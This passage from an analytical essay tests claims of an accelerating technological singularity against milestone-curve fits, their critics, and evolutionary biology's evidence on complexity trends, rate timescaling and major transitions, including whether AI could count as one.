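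Kurzweil estimates that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or basic changes of method, doubles every decade. From this he concludes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

### Curves that reach infinity in 2027 and 2029

A rate that doubles every decade grows exponentially, but the line on Kurzweil's chart can't represent exponential growth. If the rate had doubled every decade since the year 1000, it would have risen by a factor of about 10³⁰ by 2000. Earlier doublings must have taken much longer, as they do in hyperbolic growth.

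Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, made this correction. Andrey Korotayev works in Big History, a field that treats human history as one chapter in the history of the universe. He used a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had merged events from thirteen sources into what he called canonical milestones, running from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had separately compiled twenty events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the fits for both lists. With t as the year, the number of milestones per year is:

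- 2.054/(2029 − t) for the canonical milestones
- 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's list

Dividing 1 by each rate gives the typical wait for the next milestone.

| Date | Canonical milestones | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 5,900 years | 6,400 years |
| Year 1 | 990 years | 1,070 years |
| 1800 | 111 years | 120 years |
| 2000 | 14 years | 14 years |
| December 2026 | 1 year | 2 weeks |

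If 2027 means the start of that year, the second formula reaches infinity next month, and events as large as the fall of the Western Roman Empire or the Industrial Revolution should now be happening every fortnight.

Korotayev takes the fitted date as a turning point, after which global change will slow down. He thinks the fit reveals a real regularity in evolution, because the curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the canonical series and its date is so close to the one von Foerster found for population.

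The dates are much less certain than the percentage suggests. When Bellina and colleagues refitted both series, the curves reached infinity in about 2058, give or take 18 years, for the canonical milestones and in about 2016 for Panov's list. They also appear to have misdated the canonical list. They count its dates back from 2020, which puts the structure of DNA and the transistor in 1970. Both date from within a few years of 1950, which fits a count back from 2000. Counting from 2000 would change 2058 to 2038.

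### Inventions made from inventions

Bellina and colleagues also propose a mechanism, based on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea that new things arise by combining existing ones. Three elements give 7 possible combinations, if each element on its own counts as one, and ten elements give 1,023. Larger combinations are harder to make work, so the model multiplies the chance of success for a combination of i elements by αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1. With M elements, the binomial theorem gives a total of (1 + α)^M − 1. When M is large, the rate of new milestones is therefore close to

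dM/dt = νe^(βM), where β = ln(1 + α)

and ν sets the timescale. Each milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + α. If ρ stands for the rate dM/dt, the chain rule gives dρ/dt = βρ². That is the hyperbolic rule, and its solution is ρ = 1/(β(T − t)), the same form as the two fits. The refitted values of α are 0.67 for the canonical milestones and 0.84 for Panov's, so each milestone speeds up the arrival of the next by a factor of 1.67 or 1.84.

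Kurzweil came close to this equation. He assumed that computing power was proportional to knowledge, and called this conservative because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. If he had assumed that each unit of added knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, his model would have had the same form as this equation and reached infinity at a finite date.

The model also weakens Korotayev's comparison with population. Bellina and colleagues derive population growth from pairs of people, so the number of people itself grows hyperbolically. For milestones, only the rate grows hyperbolically, while the total follows a logarithm. The similar curves come from different processes, so their nearly matching dates are poor evidence of a common law.

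The infinity arises because the equation treats time as continuous, so each new element enters further combinations the instant it appears. If the model instead moves forward one year at a time, the elements that exist at the start of a year have a finite number of combinations. Any future date is a finite number of years away, so the total is finite on every date. Growth can still be extremely fast. If every combination succeeds, one element becomes 2 after one year, 5 after two, 36 after three, and about 69 billion after four.

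Bellina and colleagues use a stepwise calculation to forecast the next canonical milestones, in 2045 and 2065. They note that the continuous model reaches infinity before 2065, and conclude that the concept of a singularity doesn't apply to the stepwise form. But each gap between milestones in their calculation is about two-thirds of the previous one: 45 years, 30, 20 and so on. These gaps add up to only 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2103. The stepwise form avoids infinity only if the gaps stop shrinking, which in practice means it must take some minimum time to make a new thing and put it to use.

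### Who chose the events

The biologist PZ Myers objected on his blog Pharyngula that Kurzweil's biological milestones lead to humans because Kurzweil chose them that way. One could pick similar milestones in the ancestry of cows, and cows would then seem to have been heading for the singularity through most of the history of life.

The canonical list supports him. The last 20 of its 27 entries begin with the first primates and then follow the human line through the first apes, the split from chimpanzees and the first *Homo sapiens*. All 20 fall in the last 0.5 per cent of the period. How to group events is also a matter of judgement. The list counts the invention of zero and the fall of Rome as one milestone, and Modis notes that his dates are generally averages over such clusters. Splitting a cluster in two would shorten the gaps around it.

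Kurzweil replies in his book by combining fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The dates vary between lists, which thickens the line, but the slope stays the same. This shows that Kurzweil didn't invent the trend by picking convenient events. However, the lists are less independent than they look. Two of the fifteen are by Modis, and according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis was also one of the thirteen sources for his own canonical milestones. More importantly, people who set out to explain how humans and their machines came about will all leave out events that didn't lead to them, such as the evolution of the cow.

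Myers's objection weakens the biological half of the chart more than the human half. A list of milestones for cows would include the first ruminants and the first cattle, but little after farmers domesticated cattle about 10,000 years ago, whereas the human list continues with writing, steam engines and computers.

### Closer attention to recent events

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, also listed turning points in human history at intervals that roughly halve, converging on about 2040. He then suggested that the pattern might come from how people remember the past. Individuals and history books may give about the same space to the last ten years as to the hundred before them and the thousand before those. Any list compiled this way would show acceleration, even if important events had happened at a constant rate.

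Using fifteen lists does not remove the bias toward recent events, because their authors all lived at about the same time and would share it. The physical record is also skewed toward recent events, since older evidence has had longer to disappear.

Some of the acceleration is certainly real, though. Early humans made much the same kind of hand axe for more than a million years. Archaeologists have the axes, so a poor memory for the distant past can't explain this slow pace of change. Schmidhuber's objection undermines only the exact shape of the curve and any date that depends on it.

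A better test would use a count that officials kept at the time. Bellina and colleagues examined American patents from 1800 to 2020 and found rapid growth until about 1860. They fit the trend from 1900 onwards with an exponential, which doesn't reach infinity at any finite date. The number of distinct technology codes, which the patent office uses to classify inventions, rose only linearly until 1980. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since their number also depends on the law and on what companies find worth protecting. But they support steady exponential growth in invention much better than hyperbolic growth.

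### A chart that always points to the present

The last milestones on Kurzweil's chart were about thirty years old when his book appeared. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Kevin Drum, a blogger who also expected intelligent machines, extended the line to August 2005. By that projection, major inventions should have been about a week apart by then. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that the chart would have pointed to the present whenever someone drew it, so Benjamin Franklin could have concluded in 1800 that the singularity was about to happen.

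For example, four events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago have gaps of 500, 250 and 125 years between them, so each gap is half the age of the event before it. Plotted against that age on logarithmic axes, the three gaps lie on a straight line. In 2026, the events would date from 1026, 1526, 1776 and 1901. Someone using the same rule in 1826 would choose events from 826, 1326, 1576 and 1701, and would draw the same chart. In both cases, the line heads towards a gap of zero in the year the chart is drawn.

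But the person in 1826 has to choose different events, because the line bends if the list stays fixed and the viewer's date changes. Seen from 1926, the events of 1026, 1526 and 1776 are 900, 400 and 150 years old, while the gaps after them are still 500, 250 and 125 years. Kelly's objection therefore depends on Schmidhuber's, because Franklin would have seen the straight line only if people in every age pick milestones more densely near their own time.

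Much of the fit also comes from the choice of axes. If the next milestone has already happened, the gap between the two must be shorter than the time since the earlier one, so every point lies below a diagonal. In the canonical list, all the gaps are between a third and nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event. Even 27 dates scattered at random along such an axis, over more than nine powers of ten, would typically give a line that accounts for over 90 per cent of the variation. Korotayev's higher figure of 99.9 per cent mostly reflects how evenly the list-makers spaced their events.

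Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a line can be used to forecast only if time is on a linear axis and the quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only if there is reason to think the growth won't saturate. He said the milestone charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He also agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event.

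That answers Drum, but the chart can't be used to predict a singularity if nobody may extend it, so Kurzweil's forecast has to rest on his measurements of computing and similar technologies. It also leaves Korotayev's dates without support from the person whose chart inspired them.

Kelly reposted the essay on The Technium twenty years later and still called the singularity an illusion. A reader objected that the argument covers only smooth growth, whereas a phase change, such as water freezing, can happen suddenly while the temperature falls steadily. In a reply that appears to be his own, Kelly agreed and said such a change could come any day. This is a fair limit on his argument, since a chart of gaps between past events is not evidence for or against the claim of a break.

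### Modis and the missing milestones

Modis, who compiled the canonical milestones, is one of Kurzweil's firmest critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that all natural growth that looks exponential turns out to be logistic. Even when a logistic process has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent above it, but less than an eightfold increase remains. Modis replies that Kurzweil's stacked S-curves sit inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

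This may well be true in the end, but knowing that a curve will bend is of little use without knowing when. Modis's forecasts have been poor. He put the ceiling on internet use in the United States at 72 per cent of the population, but the share is now above 90 per cent. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's largest chip of 2012 had about 3 billion, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, about thirty times as many. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it has not declined steadily since.

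His forecast for milestones has held up better. In 2002 he fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to his list, and some twenty years later he checked them. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none appeared. On the logistic curve, change was fastest around 1990 and the next milestone is due in about 2033. He suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

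AI has since advanced very quickly. It now solves open problems in mathematics and does programming work that would take a skilled person days. If that makes it a milestone, its date falls between 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and today. That is too late for the exponential forecast, which required three milestones by 2018. Modis calculated in 2012 that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Even on a generous reading, AI's progress that year doesn't amount to several events on the scale of nuclear energy or the internet.

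An AI milestone this early would also count against Modis. The last two gaps in his list are 50 years, from modern physics to nuclear energy and the transistor, and 45 years, from those to the internet in about 1995. If the next gap were 27 to 31 years, change would still be accelerating more than thirty years after it should have peaked according to his curve. That gap would also match the stepwise calculation by Bellina and colleagues, which puts the next milestone in 2025 once its dates are corrected by twenty years.

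However, one event is a small sample, and its date depends on who compiles the list. Counting the smartphone (2007) and the gene-editing tool CRISPR (2012) as milestones can fill much of the gap that Modis found empty, while waiting until robots do most physical work may put the milestone in the 2030s, where Modis expected it. New milestones can't be used to choose between the curves until someone sets a rule for what counts before the events happen.

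## Whether evolution has a direction and speeds up

Kurzweil presents the singularity as the next stage of a process that began with the first cells. This version of the evolutionary claim assumes that evolution tends towards greater complexity or intelligence and that it is getting faster. Milestone lists can't establish either premise, because their compilers mostly picked events that led to humans, but biologists have better tests for both.

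### A random walk away from a wall

The most complex organisms today are far more complex than anything alive three billion years ago. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this rise doesn't require a tendency towards complexity. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, at a limit he called the left wall. Lineages couldn't get any simpler, so variation could spread them only towards greater complexity.

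A small simulation shows how this works. Sixteen lineages start at level 1, the lowest possible level of complexity. At each step, half of the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one. At level 1, the half that would move down stay there instead.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
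| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

After four steps, average complexity has more than doubled and one lineage has reached level 5, even though a lineage above the wall was as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. No level ever holds more lineages than level 1. In *Progress vs. Variation Part II*, the blogger prof-pangaea quotes Gould's main evidence that complexity in life is distributed the same way: bacteria, which are right next to the wall, were the most common kind of life at the start and still are.

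In a walk like this, the average distance from the wall also grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 7.5 levels after 100 steps but takes 10,000 steps to reach about 80. Unless the steps get bigger, average complexity should rise more and more slowly, whereas Kurzweil's argument requires it to accelerate.

The essay *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* objects that in Gould's account organisms wander into complexity without natural selection. But Gould's model is compatible with natural selection, which can build an eye in one lineage and remove the gut of a tapeworm in another. The overall pattern is the same as long as selection favours more complexity in some lineages and less in others.

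People interested in the singularity encountered Gould's argument about progress early. In *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress*, Broderick (1997) presented it to a mailing list of extropians, who hoped to transcend human limits through technology. A reader objected in *Re: Stephen Jay Gould and Progress* (1997) that brain sizes have increased markedly over time. However, the largest brain size would also increase if brain size followed a random walk, so a growing maximum can't settle whether evolution has a direction.

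### Passive and driven trends

The biologist Daniel McShea framed the question so that it can be tested with fossils. In his 1994 definition, which *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates, a trend is *driven* if the forces on most lineages push the same way and *passive* if they push in different directions, as in Gould's walk.

The simplest way to tell a passive trend from a driven one is to look at the least complex members of a group. In the simulations in *Evolutionary Trends*, average complexity rises in both kinds of trend, but the minimum stays near the lower limit in a passive trend and rises in a driven one. Life as a whole looks passive by this test, since bacteria still exist. But the test can mislead if selection keeps some lineages simple while pushing the rest towards greater complexity. Biologists can avoid this problem by starting from an ancestor of intermediate complexity, well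 above the lower limit. If about as many of its descendants became simpler as became more complex, the trend is passive.

McShea made this comparison for the backbones of several groups of mammals, measuring complexity by the differences between vertebrae, and found no overall tendency towards greater complexity. Some trends in other traits are driven. For example, John Alroy found in 1998 that new species of North American fossil mammals were on average about 9 per cent larger than older species of the same genus.

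*Evolutionary Trends* explains that a trend can also be driven within individual lineages but passive across the whole group. Human brain size may be an example. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) compiles the brain volumes of 193 fossil hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). The average was 454 millilitres before the genus *Homo* and 1,443 in Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Weber left out two small-brained species, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*, as side branches, but adding them barely changed the results.

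This looks like a driven trend, but in only one branch of the tree of life. Giraffes' necks also lengthened, which doesn't show that evolution in general tends towards long necks. A general tendency towards intelligence would have to appear in many lineages, and the evidence for that is mixed. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported in 2022 that mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies for about ten million years after the dinosaurs died out.

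### Complexity without selection

McShea later proposed that complexity does tend to increase, regardless of whether it is useful. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon set out the zero-force evolutionary law, which holds that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase unless selection or some constraint opposes them. By complexity they mean only how many kinds of parts an organism has and how much they differ.

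Suppose an animal has two identical segments, and in each generation random mutations make each segment one unit longer or shorter. The segments have a 50 per cent chance of matching after one generation, but only an 18 per cent chance after ten. They tend to diverge even though nothing favours the difference, because there are more ways for them to differ than to match.

In 2013, Leonore Fleming and McShea found some support for the law in laboratory fruit flies. Mutations that changed the complexity of the flies' bodies raised it more often than they lowered it. If the law is right, selection must have cancelled this tendency in the mammals' backbones, and in bacteria for billions of years.

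The law gives little reason to expect intelligence to evolve. A horse with four legs of different lengths would be more complex by this measure than an ordinary horse, but it would run worse. Brains need many different parts that work together, and only selection can preserve arrangements in which they do.

### Convergence and the one case of human intelligence

Gould thought that if the history of life started again, nothing like humans would probably appear. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on Cambrian fossils Gould had praised, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. He reasoned that few designs work well, so unrelated lineages keep evolving the same ones. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. Apes, dolphins and crows each evolved large brains for their body size and a talent for solving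 problems.

Convergence is good evidence that intelligence at about the level of a crow can evolve repeatedly. It is weaker evidence that human-level intelligence can, since no other living animal has language and technology that build up over generations. Apes, dolphins and crows also inherited the same basic vertebrate brain, so they aren't fully independent cases. Charles Lineweaver pointed out in 2008 that Australia, Madagascar and South America were isolated for tens of millions of years, and none of them produced a human-like species.

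The fact that human intelligence evolved only once doesn't show how unlikely it was. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so a second species with similar intelligence has had very little time to appear, and humans now occupy most of the places where it might. The fact that human intelligence evolved at all doesn't show that it was likely either, because anyone who asks the question must come from a planet where such intelligence evolved. More than 500 million years passed between the first animals and humans, which is some evidence against inevitability. Even if Conway Morris is right, his examples stop at human intelligence and give no reason to expect evolution to go beyond it.

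### Long stillness and short bursts

The second premise is that evolution speeds up. Niles Eldredge and Gould proposed in 1972 that most species change little for most of their existence, and that evolution happens mainly in short bursts when new species split off. They called this punctuated equilibrium. *Punctuated equilibria* (Gould and Eldredge, 1977) describes the bursts as "geologically instantaneous", though an ecologist living through one would see continuous change.

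For example, a small population might become isolated at the edge of its species' range and change into a new species over 50,000 years. If the new species then spreads and lasts for 5 million years, the change takes up about 1 per cent of its history. Fossil hunters will probably find only fossils from after the change, so the species will seem to appear suddenly.

An abrupt change in the record doesn't require a new kind of evolution, and nothing in the theory makes the bursts come closer together. Weber similarly argues that the last century of computing and genetics would look like one sudden leap to an archaeologist 40,000 years from now, although it came in many small steps. The model in *Game-Changing Innovations* produces abrupt cultural shifts from changes in culture alone, so such shifts needn't have a biological cause.

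### Why recent evolution looks fast

Biologists measure faster evolution in recent times, but much of the difference comes from how they calculate rates. They divide the amount of change by the time it took. For example, a trait might vary by 10 per cent around a fixed average. Someone who measures a 10 per cent change over ten recent years gets a rate of 1 per cent a year. Someone who finds the same change between two fossils a million years apart gets 0.00001 per cent a year. The recent rate is 100,000 times higher, even though the trait's evolution has not sped up.

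Philip Gingerich, a palaeontologist, showed in 1983 that real measurements follow this pattern: the shorter the interval, the faster the rate. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, explained how its strength depends on the kind of change. On a graph of rate against interval, with both axes logarithmic, the slope is:

- 0 if a trait keeps changing in one direction, because the change grows in step with time
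- −½ if it follows a random walk, because the change grows with the square root of time
- −1 if it moves back and forth around a fixed value, because the change doesn't grow at all

The slope was −0.24 in an experiment that selected mice for large size over 23 generations, and −0.84 in a control group without selection. Fossil measurements gave −1.02, almost exactly the slope for a trait that goes back and forth.

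Gingerich's explanation is that evolution is fast but stays within limits. From the rates he found, he calculated that mammals changing at random could have filled the range of sizes from shrew to blue whale within about 65,000 generations, less than 1 per cent of the time since the dinosaurs. After that, their size could only vary within those limits. He thinks this also explains punctuated patterns, without any special process.

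Measurement error makes the pattern stronger. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, point out that an error in measuring a bone or a DNA sequence is no larger over a million years than over ten. Dividing the error by the interval therefore adds a large false rate to short intervals and almost nothing to long ones. They modelled the measured rate over an interval t as

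rate = h/t + mt + b

where h/t is the contribution of the error, b is a constant rate, and mt allows the rate to rise or fall steadily with the interval.

They then shuffled the data, pairing each amount of change with a time interval from some other measurement, which removed any real link between change and time. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 measurements of body size, the model explained 86.9 per cent of the variation in rates in the real data and 85.6 per cent in the shuffled data. Almost the whole pattern can therefore arise without evolution speeding up or slowing down. For DNA, the shuffled data reproduced the pattern noticeably less well, so error may not account for all of it.

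The shuffling also doesn't prove that error is the only cause. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, got the same pattern from simulations in which evolution ran at a constant rate. They also found it in data, mostly from fish, on changes within a single generation, which can't be evolution across generations. Variation in the time intervals explained 99.5 per cent of the differences between six datasets in how rates vary with time, but this figure is less secure, because it fell to 39 per cent when they left out the body-size data.

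Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, also considered real acceleration as an explanation and rejected it. They saw no reason for evolution to speed up everywhere at once. More importantly, the same pattern appears among fossils. Short intervals give fast rates even when they lie in the distant past, which acceleration towards the present can't explain.

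This means that nobody can show acceleration by comparing changes over the last century with average change over millions of years, though it doesn't prove that evolution has kept a steady pace. A fair comparison needs intervals of equal length. O'Meara and Beaulieu mention one such study, which measured bird extinctions in 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate at present.

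### Culture and biology over equal intervals

Even if biological evolution hasn't sped up, the change from biological to cultural evolution could be an acceleration. Perreault (2012) tested this in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as arrowheads, cooking pots and clay pipes, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Cultural rates looked faster when measured over shorter intervals, so he used a statistical model to compare the two over intervals of equal length.

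| Interval | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in technologies |
|---|---|---|
| One month | About 1% | About 1% |
| One year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Culture evolves faster than biology, and its lead grows with time. This supports the idea that evolution sped up when humans began to pass on inventions. People can improve a tool on purpose and teach anyone how to make it, whereas in most animals genes pass only from parents to children. But Perreault found that the interval effect could explain, at least in part, why human technology seems to change faster in recent periods. His results are evidence of one increase in pace, from biology to culture, but not of continual acceleration within culture.

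The artefacts in Perreault's sample are mostly old, and he recorded only their dimensions. A later study by Armand Leroi's team found that modern songs, novels and cars change about as fast as many animal populations. Scientific American noted that this seems to contradict Perreault. Perreault told Inside Science that the animals in that study breed about once a year, so the fairer comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. Leroi's team had no data on computers, which he expected to be evolving very fast.

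Computing has improved much faster than artefacts typically change. At the pace that Epoch AI measured, the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips grew about 64-fold in the fifteen years to 2021. By Perreault's fitted line, a typical artefact changes by less than 7 per cent in that time. The comparison favours computers, because engineers work hard to improve this figure, whereas potters had no such aim for the thickness of a pot. Still, no plausible correction for the length of time over which change is measured would remove a gap that large.

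### Acceleration without a break

Some writers accept that technology evolves faster than living things but see it as a continuation of the same process. According to *The cultural evolution of technology*, complex tools are invented by populations rather than individuals, through small improvements that accumulate over generations. Birds' nests and termite mounds developed in the same way, and the big difference is speed. On this view, AI could be another, faster stage of the same pattern, which supports the claim that evolution accelerates but weakens the claim of a break.

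Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, also uses evolutionary theory, arguing that it can make an AI-driven singularity "a grounded prospect". But Erden concedes that faster versions of current AI won't be enough. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when engineers train them on something new, and their inner workings are too interconnected for people to redesign part by part. Erden also saw their dependence on existing data as a barrier to expanding knowledge, but AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, so this dependence is less of a barrier than it seemed.

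The best-known measure of continuity comes from Chaisson, the astrophysicist who accepts acceleration but rejects a discontinuity. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, ranks systems by the energy that flows through each gram of them per second. This is between 0.01 and 100 ergs for stars and galaxies, between 1,000 and 100,000 for plants and animals, and about 500,000 for an average person in modern society. Within human history, the figure took over 2 million years to double, from the australopithecines to the first hunter-gatherers, and has risen by more than half in the last 200 years.

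People use more energy than they did, but the measure exaggerates the continuity. Chaisson's figures for society include the energy that flows through cars and furnaces, yet he divides it by the weight of the people alone. Counting one tonne of machinery per person in the weight would cut today's figure to about 25,000, close to his value for australopithecines. A computer chip that does the same work with half the energy would also count as less complex by this measure.

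Chaisson distrusts forecasts and calls evolution "uncaring, and unpredictable", but he concedes that new forms of complexity are bound to emerge, which he considers "quite ordinary", and that some may eventually supplant humanity. He also sees a limit to the growth in energy use that his measure tracks. He calculates that if the world's use of non-renewable energy keeps growing by 2 per cent a year, waste heat alone will warm the Earth by 3°C in about 280 years.

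## Major evolutionary transitions, and whether AI would be one

A random walk that starts near the minimum possible complexity can raise the complexity of the most complex organisms, but it doesn't explain how single cells could give rise to an oak or a beehive. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that a few rare reorganisations made such increases possible. In *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995), they accepted that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, but suggested that some did because of changes in how living things store and transmit information.

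Major evolutionary transitions are the closest thing in evolutionary theory to the break that singularity writers predict. If AI would be such a transition, the evolutionary claim has a serious basis. Otherwise, proponents need another account of what would break.

### Eight transitions, then seven

The 1995 list begins with replicating molecules that became enclosed in compartments. It then lists the origins of chromosomes, DNA and proteins, complex cells, sex, many-celled organisms, colonies such as ants' nests, and human societies with language. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) cut the list to seven. He merged the origin of chromosomes into that of the first cells. He dropped sex, partly because mating pairs don't give birth to mating pairs, so the pair isn't a unit that reproduces. He also added plastids, the compartments where plant cells carry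 out photosynthesis, which descend from bacteria that other cells engulfed.

| Transition (2015) | New larger unit | New form of inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | Replicating molecules inside one compartment | Genes packaged in cells |
| Genetic code | Molecules that can copy themselves only as a network | A code that links genes to proteins |
| Complex cells | Two different microbes | A genome in cooperating compartments |
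| Plastids | A complex cell and a photosynthetic bacterium | A further compartment with its own genes |
| Many-celled life | Cells that stay together and divide the work | Chemical marks that keep, say, liver cells liver cells |
| Insect and similar societies | A colony | Signals and social learning |
| Societies with language | Large groups of unrelated people | Language with grammar |

There are two criteria for including an event on the list. The inheritance criterion is a change in how "information is stored and transmitted". The individuality criterion is that units which could replicate independently before the event "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit after it", and an event that meets it is a transition in individuality. Many entries meet both criteria, though the two biologists never required every transition to share every feature.

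Szathmáry also distinguishes limited from unlimited heredity to show how much a change in inheritance can matter. Heredity is limited when parents can pass on only a few types, such as a handful of alarm calls. It is unlimited when the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that ever live. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰, far more than all the cells that have ever lived. Human language is also unlimited, because speakers can always combine words into new sentences.

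*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports complaints that the original eight transitions lacked theoretical unity and that human societies fail the individuality criterion. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the 1995 list with those of two other biologists, Nick Lane and Eugene Koonin. Lane's ten great inventions include sight, warm blood and death, and Koonin's six transitions include the origin of viruses. All three lists include the complex cell but have little else in common.

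David Queller, another biologist, remarked that the framework was two books in one, about inheritance and about cooperation. Szathmáry considers this "a feature rather than a bug", because anything that evolves has to both multiply and inherit. Others have kept only the individuality criterion, and Matthew Herron's *What are the major transitions?* describes how the framework split into several versions. The narrower version is a stricter test for AI, because inventions such as magnetic tape have changed how people store information, but very few events have made anything stop reproducing independently.

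### How two microbes became one cell

All animals, plants and fungi consist of complex cells, which have a nucleus. These cells descend from a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but is only distantly related to one. According to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*, the archaeon engulfed the bacterium about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago without digesting it. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's energy.

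Before the merger, either microbe could reproduce without the other. Afterwards, the bacterium could multiply only inside its host, and its line could continue only if the host reproduced. Natural selection could then act on the pair, because a host with efficient bacteria left more daughter cells, and those cells inherited the bacteria.

The bacteria kept competing with one another inside the cell they shared. Suppose 1 per cent of them have a mutation that makes them supply less energy to the host and multiply 10 per cent faster than the rest. After 50 rounds of division, the mutants make up more than half of the bacteria, and the cell is short of energy. Selection between cells works against the mutants, because cells full of them leave fewer descendants.

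Two later changes reduced this conflict. Many of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus, which gave the host more control over its partner. Human mitochondria now have genes for only 13 proteins, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Most species also pass on mitochondria through only one parent, usually the mother. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey notes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that if both parents passed them on, nothing would prevent harmful mitochondrial mutations from spreading.

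Queller calls a merger of unrelated partners an egalitarian transition. In a fraternal transition, such as the origin of many-celled bodies, relatives stay together. A skin cell can give up reproducing because the egg or sperm cells carry nearly the same genes. The archaeon and the bacterium that merged to form complex cells were not relatives, so both had to go on reproducing, and the merger lasted because they came to reproduce together. A partnership between humans and AI would also have to link the reproduction of both partners.

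### Writing and the internet

Writing changed inheritance by letting knowledge outlast everyone who remembered it. But writing records language, which had already made cultural heredity unlimited, and language is the last transition on Szathmáry's list. Writing also doesn't come close to meeting the individuality criterion, since people have never needed it to reproduce.

Yohay Carmel, an environmental scientist, sees writing as part of a longer transition that may still be under way. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, reports that Carmel divides this transition into six steps towards a society that is itself an individual. The third step is the first Mesopotamian city-states, where writing appeared. The sixth, which Carmel proposes more tentatively, is today's global network. Carmel's evidence is that societies have grown larger, and that their members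 have become more specialised and less able to live outside them.

Nejad Kourki replies that dependence isn't the same as reproduction. Societies grow, conquer and collapse, but unlike beehives, they rarely produce daughter societies that resemble them, so natural selection has little to act on. On this view, culture may have had major transitions in the broad sense but no transition in individuality. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod try to avoid the problem by treating groups of traditions, such as all the skills needed to hunt large game, as the individuals. Nejad Kourki answers that traditions are more like traits. This is a good reply, because a hunting tradition helps a society get food much as claws help a lion.

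Szathmáry concedes part of this. He thinks human groups are too short-lived for a major transition in the purely biological sense. He still keeps language on the list because it is a powerful new form of inheritance, and because groups with a successful culture can expand or find imitators.

The internet made it much easier to copy and send information, but most of what it carries is still language, pictures and sound. The internet may also have made a transition in individuality less likely. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) argues that selection can act on a group only if the group is distinct, which requires its members to have more or stronger links with one another than with outsiders. People already belong to families, professions and religions that cut across one another, and McShea compares the effect to chocolates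 melting together in their box. The internet adds links across all these boundaries.

If the whole connected world is counted as the new unit instead, it has no parent, offspring or competitors, because there is only one. McShea admits that his judgements about human groups are impressions and suggests testing them by mapping who interacts with whom. Such a map could show that nations are more distinct than he thinks, but a single global network would still not be a population.

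### A superintelligence that does not reproduce

According to McShea, selection can favour one thing over another because it persists longer, grows faster, or leaves more offspring. An aspen clone, for example, can take over a hillside just by growing. Only reproduction builds complex adaptations quickly, because a thousand offspring can carry a thousand variations at once, whereas a single long-lived thing can only change in one way after another.

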